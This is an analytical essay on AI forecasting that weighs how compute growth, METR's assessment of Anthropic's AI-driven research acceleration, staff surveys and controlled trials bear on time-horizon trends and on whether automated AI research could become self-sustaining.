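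All these delays are calculated on the assumption that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. In the model, neither human nor AI researchers can speed up that progress, which rules out self-sustaining acceleration. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say their forecast holds only until such an acceleration begins, if it ever does.

An appendix adds human labour to the second equation. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small, but AI systems that do research would also count as labour in this equation, and their numbers could grow much faster than 1.6x a year.

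### A worked example

Suppose the best model's 50% horizon is 16 hours at the end of 2026, the lowest value that fits METR's measurements, and that it doubles every four months while a leading laboratory's R&D compute grows 4x a year. Halving compute growth on a logarithmic scale means 2x a year, since two years at 2x equal one year at 4x. The doubling time then becomes eight months. The table shows what happens if compute growth changes at the start of 2027 and the horizon responds at once:

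| Compute growth per year | Horizon doubles every | One working month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 4 months | February 2028 | April 2029 |
| 3x | 5 months | June 2028 | December 2029 |
| 2.5x | 6 months | September 2028 | July 2030 |
| 2x | 8 months | April 2029 | August 2031 |

The 2.5x row matters most because the leading laboratories' computing growth would fall to roughly that rate once they could no longer raise their share of the world's chips. Growth at that rate would delay a one-month horizon by seven months.

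Halving compute growth delays each milestone by the time that was left to reach it on the original path. A halving at the start of 2028 would therefore delay the one-month horizon by six or seven weeks and the one-year horizon by 16 months.

### Did capabilities follow compute from 2024 to 2026?

The past three years seem at first to contradict the model. Additions to the world's AI computing capacity grew roughly 6x in 2023 and only about 2.5x a year afterwards, yet capabilities improved faster. According to Epoch AI, the top score on the ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that.

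The model concerns a laboratory's own R&D compute, though, and that didn't slow down with the industry. OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. But its R&D compute doesn't seem to have grown fast enough to explain the faster progress. In the data up to 2025, OpenAI's R&D compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, about 3.3x a year, with the horizon doubling every seven months. At that ratio, R&D compute would need to grow 8x a year for the horizon to double every four months. Growth of 4x a year would only double it every six months, and OpenAI's R&D compute must have grown less than 4x in 2025, because Epoch AI finds that R&D's share of the company's compute fell that year, to about half.

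The gap between the compute growth required and OpenAI's actual growth is smaller on some estimates. Epoch AI found that the growth of METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, which would require compute to grow a little over 5x a year, still faster than OpenAI's compute grew.

A change in how laboratories use compute is the most plausible explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible trend curves by how well each predicted later results. For the ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best predictions came from separate trends for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Around the time reasoning models appeared, developers also increased reinforcement learning and let models use more inference compute on each answer. The model doesn't count inference compute,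 so any gain from it looks like a better return on R&D compute.

Shifting training compute to reinforcement learning can raise growth only for a while. A laboratory that increases reinforcement learning's share of its training compute from 1% to 50% gets a 50-fold increase without buying more chips, but it can't do so again. If such shifts caused the extra speed, the horizon's doubling time could return to about six months even with compute growing 4x a year. With compute growing 2.5x a year, the doubling time would be about nine months, and the horizon would reach one month in mid-2029.

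Laboratories may also have room to shift a larger share of their compute to training, since Whitfill and colleagues put final training runs at about a tenth of R&D compute in one of their calculations. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that such a shift could keep training compute growing 5x a year for another year or two. That would leave less compute for experiments, so algorithms might improve more slowly afterwards.

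The lag between buying chips and releasing better models explains less of the continued rise in capabilities. Companies had to install the chips they bought in 2023, run experiments on them and then train new models, so some of the effect of that year's surge probably came in 2024 and 2025. But additions of computing have now grown more slowly for almost three years, and the ECI was still rising at least as fast in 2026.

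Measurement error could account for part of the change in METR's trend. METR (2026) puts the usual error in a time horizon at about a factor of two in either direction, and more for recent models. Over two years, a four-month doubling time gives 2.6 more doublings than a seven-month one. If the first measurement were half the true value and the last were double it, error would explain two of those doublings. The choice of statistical model matters less. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), capping tasks at eight hours lowers the 50% horizon by 10–15%. Errors in METR's tasks can't explain why growth in the ECI sped up.

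The speed-up may be narrower than these indices suggest. Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks in which models get five attempts and no outside tools. The three measures on which progress did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, the subjects best suited to reinforcement learning. However, WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a speed-up would have been hard to detect.

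The ratio between compute growth and horizon growth rose by about half when laboratories changed how they trained and ran their models, so the record doesn't support treating it as fixed. Slower compute growth could still slow progress by the proportion that Whitfill and colleagues calculate, but their model doesn't predict the starting rate.

### Would algorithms keep improving if compute stalled?

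The opposing view is that algorithms improve mainly because researchers keep working on them, and would keep improving if compute stopped growing. Epoch AI notes that laboratories could still train new models on their existing chips. They could then apply each new idea to the next model.

The strongest evidence that slower growth in computing would slow AI progress is the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that most measured gains depend on growth in compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capabilities stagnate once compute stops growing.

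But they also give a good reason to doubt that version. Researchers may have found methods that suit huge training runs because they expected runs to be that large. A laboratory with a fixed amount of compute would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic researchers already do. Nobody knows how many such methods exist, since the best-funded laboratories have had little reason to look.

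Even in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic progress wouldn't stop as soon as experiment compute stopped growing. If efficiency has been growing 3.7x a year and research speed is proportional to experiment compute ($\lambda = 1$), their second equation gives a 2.3x gain in the first year after compute stops growing, about 1.5x in the second and less every year after that.

The two views differ most if compute growth stops altogether. Starting from a four-month doubling time and compute growing 4x a year, the horizon would eventually double at these intervals:

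| Compute growth per year | Algorithms depend on compute | Algorithms keep improving 3x a year | Algorithms keep improving 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 6.1 months | 4.9 months | 4.6 months |
| 2x | 8.0 months | 5.5 months | 4.9 months |
| No growth | no steady doubling | 9.0 months | 6.4 months |

Compute growth is unlikely to stop completely before 2029. If it falls to 2.5x a year at the start of 2027, METR's time horizon would double about four times in two years on the first view and about five times on the second. That difference is no larger than METR's usual error, and METR may not have long enough tasks by then to measure it. On the ECI, a rise of 14 points a year would slow to about 9 on the first view and 11 or 12 on the second. The scores would be four to six points apart after two years, and each has a margin of error of about three points. The lag makes the two views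 even harder to tell apart, because with $\lambda = 1$ algorithmic progress would take about seven months to fall halfway to its new rate after compute growth halved.

Comparing laboratories might help a little in judging which view is right. Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, according to Epoch AI. If chips get 30% more cost-effective each year for both, the first view implies that Anthropic's horizon should grow about 20% faster on a logarithmic scale. But laboratories learn from each other's methods, which would narrow the gap under either view.

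A more direct test is to hold training compute fixed and measure how much new algorithms improve a model each year, as Patel and Han did with small models. If compute growth falls to 2.5x a year, efficiency growth should drop from 3.7x to about 2.4x on the first view and stay at 3.7x on the second. Ho and colleagues wanted this kind of evidence from training runs of several sizes, to see whether the gains depend on scale, but left it for future work. The laboratories could run the test with their own newest methods, which outsiders can't see.

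## How much does AI already speed up AI research?

Whitfill and colleagues' 2025 model leaves out AI systems that do research, which is now a serious omission. The main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did up to October 2025, and that most of the difference probably comes from using AI in its own research. The report is the best evidence so far, although it covers only one company and most of its data isn't public.

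Other figures for AI's contribution range from about 1.4x to 12x. They differ mainly because they measure different things. Some measure how fast a person works, others measure how much useful work gets done, and METR's estimate is for how fast a company's models improve. Uplift can be very large on a single task and much smaller for the company as a whole.

### METR's access to Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They amounted to about two and a half full-time people and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, and data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. METR writes, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that two Anthropic researchers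 who specialise in measuring how AI affects research spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data for them.

METR's interviewers had to avoid the most sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a few pieces of data. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes the work harder for others to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to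 go faster.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the report came out, so it stood to gain from evidence that its products were improving quickly. METR had less reason to exaggerate. It took no payment, only free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. METR's team also hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi. METR explains that research has diminishing returns and depends on growth in compute, so a large speed-up would probably need a remarkable increase in some other input. The finding has since led several forecasters to bring their dates forward, thezvi reports.

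### How METR arrived at a factor of two

METR's main measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The ratio of 1.9 mentioned earlier is the growth rate of Anthropic's scores after October 2025 divided by the rate before it. It means the company's models improved about as much in the year to October 2026 as in the previous two years.

Models that the public can't use noticeably affect this result. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026. To put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones, METR used the date when most Anthropic employees got access. Anthropic had calculated 1.7x in the system card for Haiku 5.5 (the technical document published with the model). Infobae reports that METR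 attributes the difference to the newer models.

Earlier in the year, a single jump explained Anthropic's scores about as well as a lasting acceleration did. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the company's old trend in April, but the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only about 1 point above it. The estimated acceleration also varied widely, from 1.9x if the trend changed with Opus 4.5 to 4.3x if it changed with Opus 4.6. If there had been only a single jump, later models would have returned to the old rate of growth and lowered the estimate, but adding the newest models raised it.

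The size of the acceleration is less certain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's alternative analyses range from 1.1x to 2.9x, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4x. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that this estimate may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

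Other laboratories may also have sped up less. The best public ECI score has risen by about 18 points a year since GPT-5, which is 1.3 times the 14 points a year that Epoch AI gives for the period since September 2024. If the whole industry had sped up as much as Anthropic, the score should have risen by about 27 points a year. Public scores may lag behind unreleased models, but a forecaster should not assume that every laboratory is now progressing twice as fast as before.

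METR's overall judgement is about 2x for well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. Most of the METR staff who worked on the project agree. The estimate may be too high because the AECI focuses on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and because the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effect on real work.

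### Anthropic's lower estimates

Anthropic's public estimates were lower. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. The central estimate in that version was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2x plausible. According to Brinsa, METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

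METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

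In September, Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x, according to thezvi. METR's report estimated 1.9x, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so it neither confirms nor refutes Anthropic's finding. It does show that whether the speed-up is just below or just above 2x matters little for forecasting, because nobody can measure the pace of progress precisely enough to tell 1.9x from 2.1x, and either would be a large change from the old trend.

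### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. The interviews and surveys are consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and AI's contribution has grown since.

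Outsiders can do little to check the 80% figure. Ruling out compute growth still leaves other explanations, such as a larger staff, better training data or a shift towards reinforcement learning, and any of these could have coincided with better AI tools. METR had data on many of them, but the public version doesn't show how METR weighed them.

If the 80% is right, AI on its own would have raised Anthropic's pace from 1x to about 1.7x. AI must then have sped up algorithmic research by more than 1.7x, because some of the progress comes from training compute, which did not start growing faster. Suppose that compute and algorithms each supplied half of the earlier progress. Algorithms would now have to improve 2.4 times as fast:

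$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2.4 = 1.7$$

With training compute growing 5x a year, the required speed-up is 2.7x if algorithmic efficiency used to grow 3x a year and 2.2x if it grew 10x. These figures are rough because they assume that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. They still give a standard for judging the evidence on individual researchers, whose output would have to rise roughly 2.2–2.7x.

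### Why a large speed-up on one task shrinks

If coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes coding ten times faster, a project that used to take 100 hours would take 64, with 60 hours of other work and 4 hours of coding. Research would be about 1.56 times as fast. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would still take 60 hours, so research could be at most about 1.67 times as fast.

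More generally, if AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times as fast, the speed-up for the whole project is

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. They use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | AI makes it 2x faster | AI makes it 10x faster | AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.25x | 1.56x | 1.67x |
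| 60% | 1.43x | 2.17x | 2.5x |
| 80% | 1.67x | 3.57x | 5x |

Once AI has made coding ten times as fast, further gains there add little, and extending the same speedup to other kinds of work adds much more. To make research as a whole 2.4 times as fast, AI would have to make about 65% of the work ten times as fast. Coding alone is unlikely to be enough, so AI would also need to help with tasks such as designing experiments, finding out why a training run failed and interpreting results.

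The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, which may be too pessimistic. When AI can write code quickly, a researcher can test five versions of an idea instead of spending a day deciding which one to try. But someone has to review the AI's code, and an experiment that needs three days on a cluster still takes three days, however quickly the code is written.

### What code output and spending show

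Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (added to its shared codebase) in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic's contributors also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that an increase this large implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, assuming each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025. Under that assumption, all the standard economic models he tried give more than 2x.

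A simple model of this kind shows how eight times the code might give about twice the research. Suppose that coding and other work can partly replace each other, and that researchers still spend 40% of their time on coding. In a form that economists often use, output then grows with the amount of code raised to the power of 0.4:

$$8^{0.4} \approx 2.3$$

If each new line is only half as useful as an old one, the gain falls to 4<sup>0.4</sup>, or 1.7x. If coding was originally 30% of the work, eight times the code gives 1.9x even at the old quality. Kwa acknowledges that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The assumption about code quality is the easiest to doubt, since an AI model can write 500 lines almost as easily as 50. His estimate is still useful because it starts from lines of code, which the company can count, rather than from employees' impressions.

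OpenAI's researchers also now rely heavily on coding agents. Epoch AI found that their spending on these agents doubled roughly every month. OpenAI has reported a 100-fold rise in the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding. That share must have started below 1%, since it can't exceed 100%.

OpenAI could have used this compute for experiments, so it evidently considers the agents valuable. But spending doesn't measure how much extra research OpenAI gets. A laboratory may also spend heavily now to learn how to use tools that it expects to improve. Spending can't keep growing at this rate for long, because doubling every month would multiply it by about 4,000 in a year.

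### What researchers report

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In November 2025, power users at the company estimated their productivity uplift from Claude Opus 4.5 at a median of 2x and a mean of over 3x, according to a thread by Hjalmar Wijk that wunan posted on LessWrong. Wijk suspected that the numbers were inflated. In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported an uplift of roughly 4x. By October, users of the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

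| Date | AI model | Uplift reported by Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2x (median), over 3x (mean) |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | about 4x |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | about 6x |
| October 2026 | Best internal model | about 12x |

The 12x figure is hard to take literally. By Amdahl's law, a 12x speedup would require AI to remove at least 92% of the time the same work used to take, including meetings, waiting for results and deciding what to do next. The reported uplift also rose about sixfold in eleven months, while the pace of model improvement only about doubled.

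METR treats the October figure as very weak evidence, Infobae reports. The figure comes from informal Slack polls, which employees answered with little effort, and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier company survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

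In METR's own survey (2026), participants said AI made them 3 times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4–2x (both medians). METR had expected this gap. For example, someone who uses AI to make ten charts in the time one used to take has worked ten times as fast, but nine of the charts may not have been worth making. In response to identically worded questions about different dates, participants estimated that the gain in value was 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and they expected 2.5x by March 2027. METR sees tentative reasons to think that even these estimates are too high.

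Shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, *My picture of the present in AI* gave a lower outside estimate of about 1.6x for the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4x at the start of the year. Engineering is only part of research, so the gain for research as a whole would have been smaller, and well below the 2.2–2.7x that METR's guess seems to require by October. Either the tools improved a great deal in six months or one of the estimates is off.

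### What controlled experiments can measure

A randomised experiment can measure AI's effect on speed without relying on people's impressions. METR ran the best-known one in early 2025, with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it, but afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

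The slowdown is weak evidence about the far more capable agents of late 2026. But the gap between belief and measurement shows that even experts can misjudge whether a tool saves them time, which is one reason METR gives so little weight to staff surveys.

In February, METR (2026) reported a different problem with its newer study. Many developers had become so used to AI that they avoided submitting tasks they might have to do without it. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

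This kind of selection can hide most of the benefit. Suppose that all tasks take equally long without AI, and that AI makes half of them three times faster and has no effect on the rest. The true speed-up is then 1.5x. If developers keep 80% of the tasks that AI would speed up out of the experiment, the measured speed-up is only about 1.13x, even though METR has assigned every remaining task at random and timed it correctly. METR suggested shorter, more intensive experiments, in which more developers might follow the rules.

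Trials like these also measure individual coding tasks. There does not seem to be a published randomised trial of how AI affects a whole research project at a leading laboratory. Such a trial would slow the laboratory's work, because some teams would have to go months without tools that their competitors were using.

### What AI can do without people

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads", with people supervising. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these estimates, and no one has independently checked them. In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 of its engineers, who said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks, mainly tedious ones (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*).

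A share of 26% is a big change in six months, but it would not by itself double the pace of research. If Claude did 26% of the work without supervision, people would have 74% left and research would go 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would also have to help people do the remaining 74% about 1.5 times as fast. The real speedup from the 26% is probably smaller, because supervision takes time and Claude may lead some work that nobody would otherwise have done.

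On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had reached a similar milestone, an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities, and they had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI defined the milestone and did the measuring itself, so the announcement is weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

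When outside researchers have tested AI working alone, the results have been worse. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two papers is a small sample, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. But GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 also fell short on Epoch AI's office tasks in November, and METR's staff did not find the evaluations that models designed for them useful.

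METR's findings at Anthropic are compatible with these results. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not through fully autonomous contributions. According to McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. An agent that writes all the code for an experiment but misreads the outcome would fail Kirgis and colleagues' test, but it could still save weeks for a researcher who can interpret the outcome correctly.

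AI that nobody would trust to run a project can still greatly speed up researchers who choose the questions and catch the errors. But they can only do as much research this way as they have time to direct and check. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role at Anthropic, which would loosen that limit.

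## Could automated research accelerate itself?

If AI has doubled the pace at which Anthropic improves its models, the improved models should help with research even more, and the pace might keep rising by itself. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, there "would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

Cunningham and colleagues show why research might not accelerate even if AI does all of it. Each improvement to algorithms makes the AI researchers more capable, but it also uses up an idea, and the next one may be harder to find. If ideas get harder to find faster than the researchers improve, progress slows.

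### When ideas get harder to find

This section again starts from Jones's model of research, but research effort, *R*, now combines the work of human researchers, AI systems and experiments. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, *A*, is proportional to $R^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. If effort stays fixed and $\beta$ is positive, growth slows as efficiency rises. With fixed effort and $\beta = 1$, the growth rate halves each time efficiency doubles, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

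Ideas alone could sustain an acceleration only if $\beta$ were negative, meaning that each discovery made the next ones much easier. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the opposite has happened, and steady progress has needed ever more researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, studies of software and AI algorithms, such as *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, also find that acceleration needs some additional feedback.

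AI research can supply that feedback, because better algorithms produce more capable models that can then do research. Suppose that 1% more efficiency raises capability by *c*%, and 1% more capability raises research effort by *e*%. With human labour and compute fixed, the growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to $A^{\lambda e c - \beta}$. It rises as *A* rises if

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times e \times c > 1$$

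This is the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. The first factor, $\lambda/\beta$, is the return to research: the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises if research effort rises by 1%. The product of all three factors is the strength of the loop.

To see what different strengths would mean, suppose that $\lambda$ and $\beta$ both equal 1 and that efficiency is growing 3x a year when human labour and compute stop growing. Successive doublings of efficiency would then take this long:

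| Strength of the loop | First doubling | Second | Third | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (AI does no research) | 11 months | 22 months | 44 months | 15 years |
| 0.56 | 9 months | 12 months | 16 months | 30 months |
| 1 | 7.6 months | 7.6 months | 7.6 months | 7.6 months |
| 1.2 | 7.1 months | 6.2 months | 5.4 months | 4.1 months |

At a strength of 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that the equation gives infinite efficiency after about four and a half years. Some limit would stop the growth before then, so the equation can't hold for that long.

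A loop with a strength below 1 can still speed up research a lot. If people and compute keep growing as before, a loop of strength *s* eventually multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by at least 1/(1 − *s*), so a strength of 0.5 would at least double it. A speed-up like Anthropic's is therefore possible without self-sustaining acceleration.

### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They take efficiency growth of 3x a year from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. Ideally, they would measure growth in research effort by averaging the growth of each input, weighted by what laboratories spend on it. The spending shares aren't public, but laboratory staff grew 2–3x a year and computing capacity about 3.3x, so they use 3x. This gives a return of ln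 3 / ln 3 = 1, close to the 0.95 that Ho and Whitfill found for OpenAI.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models gain about 6.5 ECI points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, or 4.5 points per doubling. If a doubling of efficiency is worth as much as a doubling of compute, *c* is also 6.5, and *e* is the proportional increase in research effort for each extra ECI point. (The choice of scale doesn't affect the result, because it cancels when *e* is multiplied by *c*.)

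The condition becomes 1 × *e* × 6.5 > 1, so *e* must exceed about 0.15. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the loop would be strong enough if switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

There is almost no direct evidence for *e*, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from staff surveys. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear sign that AI made engineers faster. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a 4x uplift. Spread over 16 points, that gives

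$$e = \frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09$$

which is well below 0.15. The strength of the loop would be about 0.56.

The 4x figure for Mythos's effect on Anthropic employees' productivity is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* notes that, on one straightforward reading, the figure means Mythos is as useful to Anthropic as letting its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour. An uplift that large would radically shorten the author's timelines. Even if staff were 4x more productive, total research effort would rise by less than 4x, because research also needs experiments.

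### How much the result depends on the inputs

Cunningham and colleagues stop at that comparison. The checks below use their equation, but the arithmetic is new.

At an *e* of 0.15, an improvement of 16 ECI points would multiply research effort by about 12 (exp(16/6.5) = 11.7). The true uplift would therefore have to be three times what surveys report to change the result, and most of the evidence suggests that surveys overstate it.

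The result looks much more sensitive to algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows 10x a year, as Epoch AI guesses, and nothing else changes, the return to research rises to ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1. The threshold for *e* then falls to 0.07, and a 4x uplift is enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

But changing that number alone makes it inconsistent with the others. With training compute growing 5x a year and efficiency 10x, a *c* of 6.5 implies that the ECI should rise by 25 points a year (6.5 × ln 50). It has risen by about 15. (Efficiency growth of 3x implies nearly 18, which is too high but much closer.) To match 15 points with 10x efficiency growth, *c* has to be about 3.8. The threshold for *e* is then 0.12, and a 4x uplift still falls short.

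If *c* must always fit the observed rise in the ECI, then with a 4x uplift the loop strength is 1.18 times the share of progress that comes from algorithms. That share is 41% if efficiency grows 3x a year and 59% if it grows 10x, so the strength is between 0.48 and 0.70. The share of one half that Davidson and Houlden assumed for Forethought gives 0.59. Algorithms would have to account for 85% of progress for the strength to reach 1.

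The growth rate of research effort is a weaker part of the calculation. If effort grew only 2x a year while efficiency grew 10x, the return to research would be higher and the strength would be 1.1. Growth that slow seems unlikely given how fast the laboratories' computing capacity grew. But researchers may depend on computing capacity less than their budgets suggest, and nobody outside the laboratories can check.

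A second way to estimate *e*, without surveys, is to compare how much more AI research a laboratory gets done by running more copies of a model with how much more it gets done by using a better one. Older estimates, from 2023, imply that one extra ECI point is worth roughly 15–30% more copies. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if laboratories spend efficiently, *e* equals that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. Even at 30%, *e* reaches 0.15 only if that share is about half, and at 15% the whole budget wouldn't quite be enough.

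This also gives a rough idea of what full automation might do. A 2024 estimate put researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If AI replaced every researcher and took over the same third of the budget, *e* would be 0.05–0.10 and the loop's strength 0.33–0.65. But a laboratory with very good AI researchers would probably spend more than a third of its budget on them. The figures for the trade-off also come from models much weaker than today's.

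### What METR's November findings change

METR's work at Anthropic supports a higher figure than its survey of technical workers did, but doesn't give an uplift in the form the equation requires. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, algorithms at Anthropic now improve about 2.4 times as fast as they would without the extra help (see the previous section). Research effort must have risen by more than that, because faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner. If $\lambda$ and $\beta$ equal 1 and the past year's acceleration has left efficiency about twice as high as it would have been on the old trend, effort has risen about fivefold.

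| Increase in research effort | Source | *e* over 16 points | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | METR's survey, low end | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 2x | METR's survey, high end | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 4x | Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| 5x | Inferred from METR's work at Anthropic | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 12x | Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 0.16 | 1.01 |

The last row shouldn't count as evidence of a self-sustaining acceleration, even though it seems to reach the threshold. The Slack polls behind it are weak evidence, and the 16-point gap is too small because the 12x refers to Anthropic's best internal model, which must be well ahead of Opus 4.8. Neither METR's public report nor the coverage of it seems to give that model's ECI. If the model scores 25 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *e* is 0.10 and the strength is 0.65. The fivefold estimate also falls if it covers more than 16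 points.

These averages may hide a loop that is getting stronger, because *e* isn't constant. Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The average since early 2025 can therefore be below the threshold while the latest models are above it.

Reported uplift doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the best internal model a few months later. Taken literally, this implies that *e* is above 0.15 if the two models are less than about 4.5 points apart. At twice the pace of 14 or 15 points a year, Anthropic would gain 4.5 points in about two months, so a gap of a few months suggests that the models are further apart than that and *e* is slightly below 0.15. Unlike the average, this estimate is close enough to 0.15 that modest errors could move it to the other side.

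Other signs suggest that *e* is rising. In Anthropic's tests of choices about how to proceed with AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's automation data that Claude will lead most of the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Even if he is right about automation, the loop's strength may be below 1.

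### Gains from revenue and investment

All these calculations hold compute fixed. In practice, more capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips, which raise capability again. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, April 2026) analyses such loops. As Cunningham and colleagues apply its result to AI, loops too weak to sustain an acceleration separately can sustain one together.

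If *y* is the proportional increase in income for each ECI point, and data is left out, their condition becomes

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}ec + yc + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}ycs > 1$$

The first term is the loop through algorithms, the second is the loop through training compute, and the third covers compute for experiments and for running AI researchers, where *s* is compute's share of research effort. The formula assumes that twice the income buys twice as many new chips.

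For the leading laboratories, *y* may be large. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) finds that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7x in 2025. If better models caused all of that growth and the ECI rose 15 points, *y* was about 0.10 and the second term was 0.67. Adding the first term, 0.56 from the loop through algorithms, gives 1.23. If better models caused revenue to grow only 2.7x a year, the two terms would still add up to 1.

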